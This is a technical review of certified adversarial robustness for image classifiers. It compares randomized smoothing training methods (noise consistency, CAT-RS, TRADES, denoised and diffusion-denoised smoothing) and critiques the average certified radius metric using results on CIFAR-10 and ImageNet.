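TRADES also gives up clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 gradient steps at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy, while TRADES gave 84.0% and 55.4%. This 11.2-point drop in clean accuracy is not directly comparable to the 29-point drop for a larger σ, because the two numbers measure different things.

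The first clean accuracy is measured with single passes on images without noise, and the second with votes over noisy copies. The robust accuracies are also hard to compare, because the 55.4% is an upper estimate in the L∞ norm, while a certified accuracy is a lower bound in L2. The two results also come from different networks.

Converting an L2 certificate to L∞ still does not give a fair comparison with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside an L2 ball of radius 1.74, so a certified L2 radius of 1.75 covers it. At σ = 0.5, the noise-consistency network certifies 16.1% of images at that radius, so the true L∞ robust accuracy of its smoothed classifier is at least about 16%. The TRADES network's true L∞ robust accuracy is at most about 55%, and these bounds do not establish which classifier is more robust. The conversion also penalises smoothing, because the L2 ball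 is much larger than the L∞ ball and the certificate must cover perturbations that the TRADES test does not include.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy on photographs to limited training data. They doubt that it has the same cause as in the striped toy example that motivates TRADES. In that example, the classes lie closer together than the perturbation budget, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. But people cannot see the perturbations in photographs, so they can classify the images both accurately and robustly. Neural networks can fit even random labels, so they can probably represent an accurate and robust classifier too.

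In linear regression, extra training points can increase the error even when every label is correct. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and x₂ varies much more than x₁, with a mean square of 9 compared with 1. The learner picks the rule with the smallest weights among those that fit its data exactly.

1. From the single point (0, 0, 1) with y = 1, it learns ŷ = x₃. It misses the x₁ term, so its mean squared error is 1.
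2. Now add the point (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both points give ŷ = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃.
3. The weight on x₁ is now closer to the truth, but x₂ has acquired a weight it should not have. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with mean zero, the error rises to ¼ · (1 + 9) = 2.5.

The preference for small weights spreads the new information equally over x₁ and x₂, and the error on x₂ matters more because x₂ varies more. Enough additional points would determine all three weights and remove the error. Similarly, training on perturbed images can give a network correct information about the inputs near those images and still make it less accurate elsewhere, until it has enough data.

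The account predicts that the cost should shrink as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training does narrow with more labelled images. Robust self-training, the method by which Carmon and colleagues used half a million unlabelled images, provides another test. In the linear setting, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that it never has a higher clean error than the ordinary estimator, given enough unlabelled data to know how the inputs are distributed, and that its robust error then equals its clean error. Their neural networks, all with the same architecture, gave these results:

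| Training | Clean accuracy, labelled images only | Clean accuracy, with unlabelled images | Robust accuracy, labelled images only | Robust accuracy, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

The extra images improve both robust methods on both measures, but they also improve the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between methods in the same column. With the extra images, TRADES gives up 6.7 points of clean accuracy instead of 11.2, and adversarial training gives up 4.6 instead of 7.9. This trend supports the finite-data account. However, training on eleven times as many images closed less than half of each gap, and the experiment cannot show whether more images would close the rest.

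If any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives every input the class of its nearest image is perfectly accurate and cannot be fooled by a perturbation shorter than r, because the perturbed input is less than r from its original and more than r from every image of another class. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report that common image datasets are separated by more than the usual perturbation budgets require, and conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

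This rules out the striped example as a model of those datasets, but it proves only that a suitable classifier exists. The nearest-image rule is perfect on images whose labels it is given, but it classifies new photographs poorly. Finding a robust classifier that generalises from 50,000 images is a separate problem, which the finite-data account addresses.

Neither argument fully covers randomized smoothing, where the base classifier has to recognise images under heavy noise. Even perfect knowledge of the classes might not be enough. Take a one-dimensional class that occupies the interval from −1 to 1, with another class on both sides. The point at zero has a true robust radius of 1. A smoothed version of the perfect classifier gives it these certificates:

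| σ | p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | none, misclassified |

As σ grows, more of the noise lands outside the interval, and eventually the smoothed classifier predicts the surrounding class instead. Mohapatra and colleagues call this shrinking and prove that it affects bounded regions in any number of dimensions. The effect is stronger in high dimensions. A ball of radius 1 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would vanish at σ ≈ 0.018, because practically every noisy copy would fall outside it. Real classes can't be shaped like that, since networks can still classify images at σ = 0.5. With a single flat boundary, smoothing doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary at every σ, apart from sampling error.

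The accuracy lost to smoothing depends on σ and the shape of the class regions, and more data can't recover all of it. The drop caused by λ is easier to reduce because it arises in training.

### Treating easy and hard images differently

Noise-consistency training applies the same consistency weight λ to every image. Some images become unrecognisable under certain noise draws, and training the network to agree on all noisy copies of these images can only make it memorise noise or become less accurate elsewhere. Jeong and colleagues' confidence-aware training for randomized smoothing (CAT-RS) therefore adjusts the loss for each image. It uses the share of noisy copies that the network currently classifies correctly to estimate how robust its prediction on that image can become.

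For each image, a training step works as follows.

1. Draw four noisy copies and record the share p̂ that the network gets right.
2. Draw a number K from the binomial distribution with four trials and success probability p̂, and raise it to 1 if it is zero.
3. Add up the cross-entropy losses of the K easiest copies and ignore the rest.
4. If K = 4, search within a small ball around each noise draw for the noise that moves the prediction furthest from a target ŷ, measured by KL divergence. Add the largest of the four divergences to the loss, with weight λ.

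If the network gets three of the four copies right, K is 4 with a probability of 0.75⁴, or 32%. Otherwise, the loss omits at least the hardest copy and the worst-case term. If all four copies are correct, the loss always includes every copy and the worst-case term. The target ŷ is normally the smoothed prediction of another network already trained with Gaussian augmentation, but the average prediction over the noisy copies also works. With that average, the worst-case term resembles a combination of noise consistency and TRADES, because it compares noisy predictions with their mean and searches for the worst disagreement.

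The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at a radius of 2σ. SmoothMix is another attack-based method, which also trains on mixtures of images.

| Training method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 76.6% / 42.2% | 65.7% / 22.0% | 47.1% / 6.6% |
| Noise consistency | 75.8% / 58.1% | 64.3% / 36.2% | 46.3% / 16.6% |
| SmoothMix | 77.1% / 57.9% | 61.8% / 37.2% | 45.1% / 17.2% |
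| CAT-RS | 76.3% / 58.8% | 62.3% / 38.5% | 43.2% / 19.3% |

CAT-RS has the highest ACR in this comparison at each noise level (0.562, 0.757 and 0.815, against 0.552, 0.720 and 0.756 for noise consistency). At σ = 0.25, it beats noise consistency at every radius. At the two higher noise levels, it has two to three points less clean accuracy than noise consistency and two to three points more certified accuracy at 2σ. Noise consistency might have achieved the same result with a larger λ. When Jeong and colleagues varied the weights of both methods on MNIST, CAT-RS gave more certified accuracy for the same clean accuracy.

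The ImageNet result is better evidence that certified accuracy can improve without a loss of clean accuracy. At σ = 1.0, CAT-RS matches Gaussian augmentation on clean images (44%) and at radius 0.5 (38%), and beats it at every larger radius, with 27% against 19% at radius 2.0. Noise consistency had lost three points on clean images. The sample is again 500 images, but CAT-RS is at least level with noise consistency at all eight radii. The drawback is that CAT-RS takes about as long to train as SmoothAdv.

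Jeong and colleagues also tested smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 images with fog, blur, compression and other common distortions. CAT-RS averaged 70.1% accuracy, noise consistency 65.6% and Gaussian augmentation 64.4%. Stability training, which was designed for distorted images, had the lowest average, 60.7%.

### Changing the noise instead of the loss

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to reduce the larger drop in clean accuracy, the one caused by σ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) attribute it to using one σ for all images. For a given classifier, the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies widely from image to image, so any single value is too high for some and too low for others.

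If σ is chosen separately for each image, an attacker who alters the image might also change the choice of σ. Sun and colleagues address this by certifying the choice too. A smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list and certifies a radius R_σ within which that choice cannot change. An ordinary smoothed classifier then uses the chosen σ to label the image and certifies a radius R_c for the label. Within the smaller of the two radii, neither σ nor the label can change. The two steps share a permitted error rate of 0.1%, and choosing σ adds about 60% to the computation at test time.

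On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 over earlier methods that adapt σ to the input. A relative gain of 20% would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%, for example. Their absolute figures are not directly comparable with those of ResNet-110 networks trained from scratch, because they use a diffusion model to remove noise before classification.

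Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, vary the noise from pixel to pixel. They keep the ResNet-110 and the usual CERTIFY settings and report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii. If pixel i gets σ_i times the base noise, the certified L2 radius is the ordinary one multiplied by the smallest σ_i. Extra noise on unimportant pixels therefore doesn't directly increase the radius, so the gain must come from a higher p_A, for instance because the important pixels receive less noise than the rest.

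The largest gains come from a version that computes the noise pattern from the clean image and keeps it fixed for all perturbed copies. This makes the proof valid, but a deployed system has to compute the pattern from whatever image it receives. If an attacker has already altered that image, the pattern will be different and the certificate for the clean image will no longer apply. The versions with one noise pattern for the whole dataset avoid this problem, but Hong and colleagues report only slight improvements in certified radius for them, and a decrease on CIFAR-10 for the hand-designed patterns.

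Lin and colleagues try to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that comes from training with noise. They certify networks trained only on clean images and report stronger certificates than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their method estimates the effect of the noise from the network's slope at the clean image, an approximation they derive for small noise. At σ = 0.5, however, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image so far that a network trained on clean images is unlikely to be approximately linear over that distance. Until someone checks these certificates against direct sampling at the same σ, they are weaker evidence than the certified accuracies of networks trained with noise.

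## Whether a larger average radius means a more robust classifier

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, noise consistency raised the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.525 to 0.720. Sun and colleagues argue that such a rise is poor evidence of robustness. They surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from 2020 to 2024, ten of which claimed the best results to date. Eight of those ten used the ACR, and seven of these, including Jeong and Shin's, did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

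In a 2025 ICML paper, Sun and colleagues argue that a classifier that ignores its input can have a large average certified radius (ACR), that easy images affect ACR far more than hard ones, and that the number of noisy copies used in certification can change how two classifiers rank by ACR.

### A classifier that ignores its input

A classifier that always predicts "cat" is right on the 10% of CIFAR-10 test images that show cats. All noisy copies get the same vote, so each of these images gets the largest radius that sampling allows, about 3.81σ. The ACR is therefore about 0.38σ, or 0.762 at σ = 2, slightly more than the 0.756 that noise consistency reached at σ = 1.

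Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR if the certification uses enough noisy copies. With K classes, the most common class has at least 1/K of the images, so the ACR is at least (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), where N is the number of noisy copies and α the permitted error rate. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the radius grows without limit. (Their formula for the required N has its fraction upside down, but the argument holds.)

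This growth is extremely slow. At σ = 1 with ten classes, the constant classifier would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ noisy copies per image to reach 0.756. Raising σ is a much easier way to increase its ACR, but papers normally compare ACRs at the same σ. At σ = 1 the constant classifier scores 0.38, well below Gaussian augmentation. The proof therefore rules out the ACR as an absolute measure of robustness, but it does not by itself invalidate the published comparisons.

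### Why easy images dominate the average

At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76 to an image's certified radius but changes the prediction on only nine of every thousand noisy copies. Raising p_A from 0.4 to 0.6 changes 200 predictions per thousand and certifies an image that had no certificate, but it adds only 0.25 to the radius. Just above one half, each additional correct prediction per thousand adds about 0.0025, while near the sampling limit the radius rises more than a thousand times as steeply. Below one half, additional correct predictions add nothing unless the radius formula also uses the runner-up's probability, as Delattre and colleagues point out.

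The steep rise near p_A = 1 comes from the certificate itself, because near-unanimous votes do prove a larger safe distance. The ACR rests on the further assumption that a unit of radius is worth the same on every image. Sun and colleagues show the effect with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, and another has p_A = 0.9 on every image. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the constant classifier has an ACR of 1.91 and the other about 1.26. But the constant classifier certifies only half of the images at any radius, while the other certifies practically all of them up to about 1.26 and none much beyond. The second is plainly better for a user worried about perturbations of length 1, but the first has the higher ACR because the average gives equal weight to all radii up to 3.81.

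### How the number of noisy copies changes the ranking

The same two classifiers swap places as the number of noisy copies grows:

| Noisy copies | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR with p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

As the number of noisy copies grows, the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify keeps increasing, while the radius for p_A = 0.9 levels off at 1.28. This difference matters most to someone who chooses a classifier from a paper that used 100,000 copies and then deploys it with far fewer.

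Certified accuracy also depends on the number of noisy copies sampled. At radius 1, the second classifier certifies about a fifth of the images with 200 copies and nearly all of them with 100,000. The objection therefore applies to any metric computed from sampled radii.

### What newer training methods do to hard images

Sun and colleagues call an image hard if p_A, here the share of its noisy copies that are classified correctly, is below one half. They compared the distribution of p_A on CIFAR-10 for Gaussian augmentation and newer methods, including noise consistency, SmoothAdv and CAT-RS. The newer methods all give more images with p_A near one and more with p_A near zero. Gaussian augmentation has the most images with p_A above any threshold between 0.5 and about 0.65. They also found more images below one half with the newer methods on ImageNet, although CAT-RS matched the clean accuracy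 of Gaussian augmentation there at σ = 1.

For noise consistency, the loss of clean accuracy is larger than in Jeong and Shin's comparison because Sun and colleagues strengthened the baseline. They trained it on four noisy copies per image instead of one. Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by the ACR:

| σ | Gaussian augmentation, one copy | Gaussian augmentation, four copies | Noise consistency |
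|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.6% / 0.424 | 81.3% / 0.486 | 75.8% / 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 65.7% / 0.525 | 68.7% / 0.562 | 64.1% / 0.716 |
| 1.0 | 47.1% / 0.511 | 51.5% / 0.534 | 45.7% / 0.757 |

Noise consistency has clean accuracy 4.6 to 5.8 points lower than the stronger baseline. Extra copies alone account for about half of its ACR gain at σ = 0.25, but less than a tenth at σ = 1.0. The stronger baseline has an advantage, since noise consistency normally trains on only two copies.

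To see which images most influence training, Sun and colleagues measured the average gradient size on easy and hard images at σ = 0.5. The ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for Gaussian augmentation, 0.78 for noise consistency, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS. Noise consistency therefore gives easy images more relative weight than Gaussian augmentation does, but hard images still have the larger gradients. The ratio is only a rough guide to ACR, because SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than noise consistency but a lower ACR.

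### Raising the average by neglecting hard images

These comparisons don't prove that neglecting hard images raises the ACR. To test this, Sun and colleagues took Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10 and made three changes after 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs:

1. They discarded every training image with p_A below 0.5 (below 0.4 at the two higher noise levels). This removed 9% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0.
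2. Every ten epochs, they estimated the radius of each remaining image from 16 noisy copies and reweighted the data, so that images with a large radius appeared up to about 1.6 times as often as the others.
3. When the network classified a noisy copy correctly, they searched for other noise of the same length that would make it fail, and trained on that.

None of these changes penalises disagreement between predictions. At σ = 1.0 they gave the following results, where the columns after the ACR show certified accuracy at each radius:

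| Training method | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation, four copies | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Noise consistency | 0.757 | 45.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 16.6% | 11.6% |
| Discarding | 0.665 | 46.8% | 37.6% | 28.7% | 20.2% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.736 | 48.8% | 40.3% | 31.4% | 22.9% | 15.2% | 8.7% |
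| All three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 25.6% | 20.6% | 16.1% |

Together, the three changes beat the best earlier ACR, which was 0.815 for CAT-RS. The results are closer at the two lower noise levels, where the reported ACRs of 0.564 and 0.760 exceed those of CAT-RS by 0.002 and 0.003. Averaging over three random seeds gives 0.561 and 0.759. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues left out the reweighting and still recovered 85% to 97% of the best method's ACR gain over Gaussian augmentation.

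Discarding and reweighting, with no consistency term and no attack, comes within 0.021 of the ACR of noise consistency and has higher certified accuracy at every radius below 1.5. Choosing which images to train on can therefore achieve much of what the consistency loss does at σ = 1.0.

The experiment also shows that ignoring hard training images need not make a classifier worse. At σ = 0.25, discarding them left clean accuracy almost unchanged (81.2% against 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points at radii from 0.25 to 0.75. Presumably the network could not have learned many of the discarded images under that much noise anyway. With all three changes at σ = 1.0, however, clean accuracy falls by 9.5 points.

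### Whether certified accuracy rose as well

Defenders of the newer methods can reply that certified accuracy at fixed radii rose along with the ACR. Sun and colleagues themselves write that the field has made progress. When the sampling budget is fixed, they recommend choosing a radius first and then reporting the best certified accuracy at any σ. Applied to their own CIFAR-10 results, this gives:

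| Radius | Gaussian augmentation, four copies | Noise consistency | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 67.4% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 46.0% | 48.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 16.6% | 20.6% |

The reply holds at radius 0.5 and above, where certified accuracy is 7 to 12 points higher with noise consistency than with the stronger baseline. It fails at small radii, since the gain at 0.25 is less than a point and noise consistency is 5.5 points worse on clean images. A user who expects only very small perturbations would do about as well with Gaussian augmentation on four noisy copies.

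Sun and colleagues designed the method in the last column to exploit a weakness of the ACR. Yet by the metric they recommend instead, it beats noise consistency at every radius, and from 0.25 on it is the best of all the methods they compared. This complicates their critique, because in this case a high ACR did accompany better certified accuracy at most radii. But picking the best network for each radius hides costs. At σ = 0.5, for example, the same method has the lowest accuracy of all at small radii.

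### Reporting the distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues propose reporting the whole distribution of p_A when sampling budgets vary, with p_A estimated from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. For each value p, the distribution gives the share of test images whose p_A is at least p. Apart from sampling error, certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images whose p_A is at least Φ(r/σ), so at a single σ the distribution contains the same information as the full certified accuracy curve.

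Its advantage is that readers can convert it to another budget without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 requires p_A to be at least 0.69 in principle. With only 100 noisy copies and a permitted error rate of 1%, p_A has to be about 0.81 for its lower bound to reach 0.69. For the network trained with all three changes, 31.6% of the test images have a p_A of at least 0.81. The same network certifies 36.5% at this radius with 100,000 copies, so using only 100 lowers the result by about five percentage points.

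Under this proposal, one network beats another only if it has the larger share for every p from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs therefore have no winner, such as noise consistency and Gaussian augmentation, which are each better over part of the range. CAT-RS, however, beats noise consistency over the whole range at σ = 0.25. Leaving pairs unranked seems right when the choice depends on which perturbations a user expects, but it is inconvenient for anyone who needs a single number to maximise when tuning a training method.

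The distribution still doesn't show which images fail. Sun and colleagues warn that a face-recognition model with a high ACR could consistently fail on some people's faces. Two networks can have the same distribution over all images and fail on different people, so finding this problem would require separate results for each person or class.

### Which metrics papers use now

Practice has changed only in part. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, a follow-up by three of the critique's four authors, reports certified accuracy at each radius in its main results. Sun and colleagues still use the noise-consistency loss to train the network that picks σ for each image, because they consider this loss the fastest of the competitive methods. Adding the loss slightly lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones.

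Several other recent papers report certified accuracy at fixed radii, including the one by Lin and colleagues and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025). *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* also lists certified accuracies, but it still presents the ACR as a measure of overall robustness and claims a record of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1.0. Its ACRs are not directly comparable with those computed from 100,000 noisy copies, because it uses 10,000, which limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ instead of 3.8σ.

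Researchers in neighbouring fields also use the ACR. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025), which concerns models of networks of facts, reports both the ACR and the ACR divided by σ. Dividing by σ removes the direct reward for raising σ but leaves the bias towards easy inputs.

Certified accuracy can also mislead. It depends on the formula used for the radius. At σ = 1, when the top class has 99% of the votes and the runner-up 1%, the formula in the smoothed majority vote paper gives a radius of 1.80, while that of Cohen and colleagues gives 2.33. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) chose certified accuracy because it counts wrong answers and abstentions as failures, so always predicting the most common class earns a high score only if that prediction is correct. But if 90% of the traffic were harmless, a classifier that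 called everything harmless would have 90% certified accuracy at every radius up to the sampling limit.

### What a certificate leaves unprotected

Even a classifier with high certified accuracy at the right radius may be too slow to certify in practice. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that certification can use a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of samples with little loss of radius or accuracy.

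How much the radius shrinks with fewer samples depends on p_A. With 1,000 samples instead of 100,000, the radius of an image with a unanimous vote falls by about 35%, from 3.81σ to 2.46σ. At p_A = 0.9, it falls only from about 1.26σ to 1.1σ. Using fewer samples therefore reduces the radius most for networks with near-unanimous votes, which consistency training aims to produce.

A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was computed for. Seferis and colleagues certify whether a model that answers questions about images gives a harmful or harmless response, but only against changes to the image, not to the text of the question. The intrusion-detection paper certifies L2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15, but an L∞ attack that changes each relevant feature by up to 0.05 can have an L2 length of 0.19 to 0.26. Cullen and colleagues add that current certified radii are often too small to rule out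 perturbations that people cannot see, and that L2 certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the image.

They also object to describing the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because the certified image may itself be one. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat enough that the smoothed classifier labels nearly every noisy copy "dog", the altered photograph receives a large certificate for "dog".

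The certificate is still useful against an attacker whose perturbations have a known maximum length. If the certified radius around the received image exceeds that length, the original image lies inside the certified ball and must get the same prediction. The attacker therefore hasn't changed the result, even if the user can't tell whether an attack took place. The certificate doesn't help if the classifier was wrong about the original image or if the attacker can exceed the assumed maximum.

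Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates can weaken security. An attacker can use a published radius to rule out places to search for adversarial examples, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also expect users who hear of a "guarantee" to neglect other defences. They support this expectation by comparison with differential privacy, where a formal guarantee can turn into advertising, but give no evidence of how people use certified classifiers.

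## Consistency terms with denoisers and pretrained models

Gaussian augmentation and the consistency losses built on it require training a network to recognise heavily noised images. The strongest available classifiers were trained on clean images, often far more than most people could use for retraining. An alternative is to remove the noise before classifying. In such a system, a consistency loss can train the denoiser, the classifier, or a network that chooses the noise level.

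### Denoised smoothing

Salman and colleagues, who also devised SmoothAdv, introduced denoised smoothing in 2020. They put a denoiser D in front of a finished classifier F and treat the pair as the base classifier:

f(x + δ) = the most probable class in F(D(x + δ)), with δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The obvious way to train D is to minimise the squared error between the denoised image and the clean one. But squared error counts only the size of a mistake, whether or not it changes the predicted class. Salman and colleagues' stability objective depends on the classifier's answer instead:

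−log F_c(D(x + δ)), where c is the class that F gives the clean image x.

This adapts stability training to a fixed classifier F, so only the denoiser D is trained. F's prediction on the clean image is a sensible target because F learned from clean images. This largely answers the main objection to stability training, that a smoothed classifier never uses that prediction. F also can't reduce the loss by becoming less confident, because its weights are fixed. However, D inherits F's mistakes. If F labels a photograph of a cat "dog", D learns to produce an image that F also labels "dog".

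*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports that Salman and colleagues got their best results by training the denoiser with the stability objective alone. Even so, denoised smoothing certified 41% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 43% for Gaussian augmentation. On ImageNet it certified 33%, compared with 49%. Keeping the classifier unchanged therefore reduced certified accuracy much more on large images than on small ones.

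### Diffusion models as denoisers

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues replaced the specially trained denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise at many levels. Their method processes each noisy copy x + δ as follows.

1. Find the step of the diffusion model whose noise matches σ. At each step, the model expects the clean image multiplied by √a plus standard Gaussian noise multiplied by √(1 − a), where a shrinks as the noise grows. The right step has (1 − a)/a = σ².
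2. Multiply the noisy copy by √a, so that it looks like an input the model knows.
3. Let the model estimate the noise once, subtract the estimate and undo the scaling.
4. Classify the result.

Diffusion models usually take colour values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles all distances. A σ of 0.5 therefore becomes 1.0 on their scale, and the matching step has a = 0.5. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues use a single step because repeated denoising is slow and its errors accumulate.

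With no further training, this method certified 63.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Networks trained with noise consistency had certified 58.1% and 50%. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, however, the denoiser certified fewer images than those networks, 32.1% compared with 36.2%.

These comparisons also depend on the strength of the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used large vision transformers trained on additional images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* put a diffusion denoiser in front of an ordinary ResNet-110 and reached a certified accuracy of only 45.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, about two points more than Gaussian augmentation achieves with the same architecture.

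### What the denoiser gets wrong

If the true noise is σε and the model estimates it as σε̂, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise remains in the denoised image, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ, in both the L2 norm and a measure of perceptual difference. A single denoising step estimates the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so heavy noise probably also causes blurred details.

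The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as covariate shift. Sometimes the denoiser even produces an image that looks like a different class, which Carlini and colleagues call hallucination.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images with the true labels and ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 32.1% to 35.5%. The method amounts to Gaussian augmentation with a denoiser between the noise and the classifier. As with plain Gaussian augmentation, the loss does not directly reward agreement between copies of an image. Later methods try to improve on this fine-tuning.

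### Training on the noise that the denoiser misjudges

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* trains the classifier with adversarial noise instead of random noise. Training starts from a random draw ε₀ and searches nearby for the ε that maximises −log F_y(x̂(ε)), where x̂(ε) is the denoised image. It then updates the classifier on that image. By default, the search takes one step, which on CIFAR-10 moves every entry of ε by 0.1, about a tenth of its typical size.

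The search and the update both use the true label, so this is not a consistency loss. It is closer to SmoothAdv, but it attacks the noise instead of the image. The table compares it with fine-tuning on random noise, using the same denoiser and classifier:

| Dataset and radius | Random noise | Searched noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 42.8% | 46.6% |
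| ImageNet, 0.5 | 68% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 59% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 39% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 22% | 29% |

The ImageNet results come from only 100 images, so the gain at radius 2.0 amounts to one image. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-110 fine-tuned on random noise certifies 42.8% at radius 1.0, while Carlini and colleagues reached only 35.5% with a much stronger classifier on the full test set. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the seven-point gap, so the gains within the table are more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

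On MNIST, networks without a denoiser did better at small radii. Noise consistency certified 98.0% of digits at radius 0.5, compared with at most 94.6% for the searched noise, which did better only at radius 1.25. The search lengthens training because each step needs a gradient through the denoiser, but certification takes as long as in Carlini and colleagues' method.

### Leaving out images that denoising has ruined

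If denoising hallucinates and turns a cat into something that looks like a dog, fine-tuning on that image with the label "cat" trains the classifier to make a mistake. To avoid this, *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adapts an idea from CAT-RS and uses the classifier itself to select which images to leave out. The method, FT-CADIS, processes each training image in four steps.

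1. Add noise and denoise M times, with M = 4 on CIFAR-10 and M = 2 on ImageNet.
2. Keep the copies that the classifier labels correctly and treat the rest as hallucinated. If none are correct, keep the one with the highest logit for the true class.
3. Add up the cross-entropy of the copies kept and divide by M.
4. If all M copies were correct, search within an L2 distance of about 0.25 around each denoised copy for the image whose prediction differs most, in KL divergence, from the average prediction over the M copies. Add the largest divergence found to the loss, with weight λ.

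The last step resembles the worst-case term in CAT-RS, with the average prediction as its target. The search changes the denoised image directly, so its gradients don't have to pass through the denoiser.

The selection can treat the classifier's own errors as hallucinations, especially early in training, when the classifier has been trained on few denoised images. Jang and colleagues therefore repeat the selection at every update. As the classifier improves, the selection keeps more copies, and the KL term applies to more images.

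On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues train only 0.9 million of the classifier's 87 million weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B has only a few columns and A has the same number of rows. If that number is four, correcting a 768 × 768 matrix takes 6,144 new weights instead of 589,824. They correct two matrices in each attention layer this way and also train the final classification layer, which accounts for most of the 0.9 million. The denoiser stays fixed. Fine-tuning therefore takes fewer resources, but certification still sends every noisy copy through a denoiser with 552 million weights.

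To see what each part contributes, they compared several versions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0:

| Fine-tuning loss | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all copies | 0.633 | 54.4% | 28.1% |
| The same with the KL term | 0.726 | 52.4% | 31.2% |
| Selected copies with the KL term (FT-CADIS) | 0.784 | 48.1% | 32.5% |
| FT-CADIS with the KL term on every image | 0.374 | 11.2% | 10.2% |

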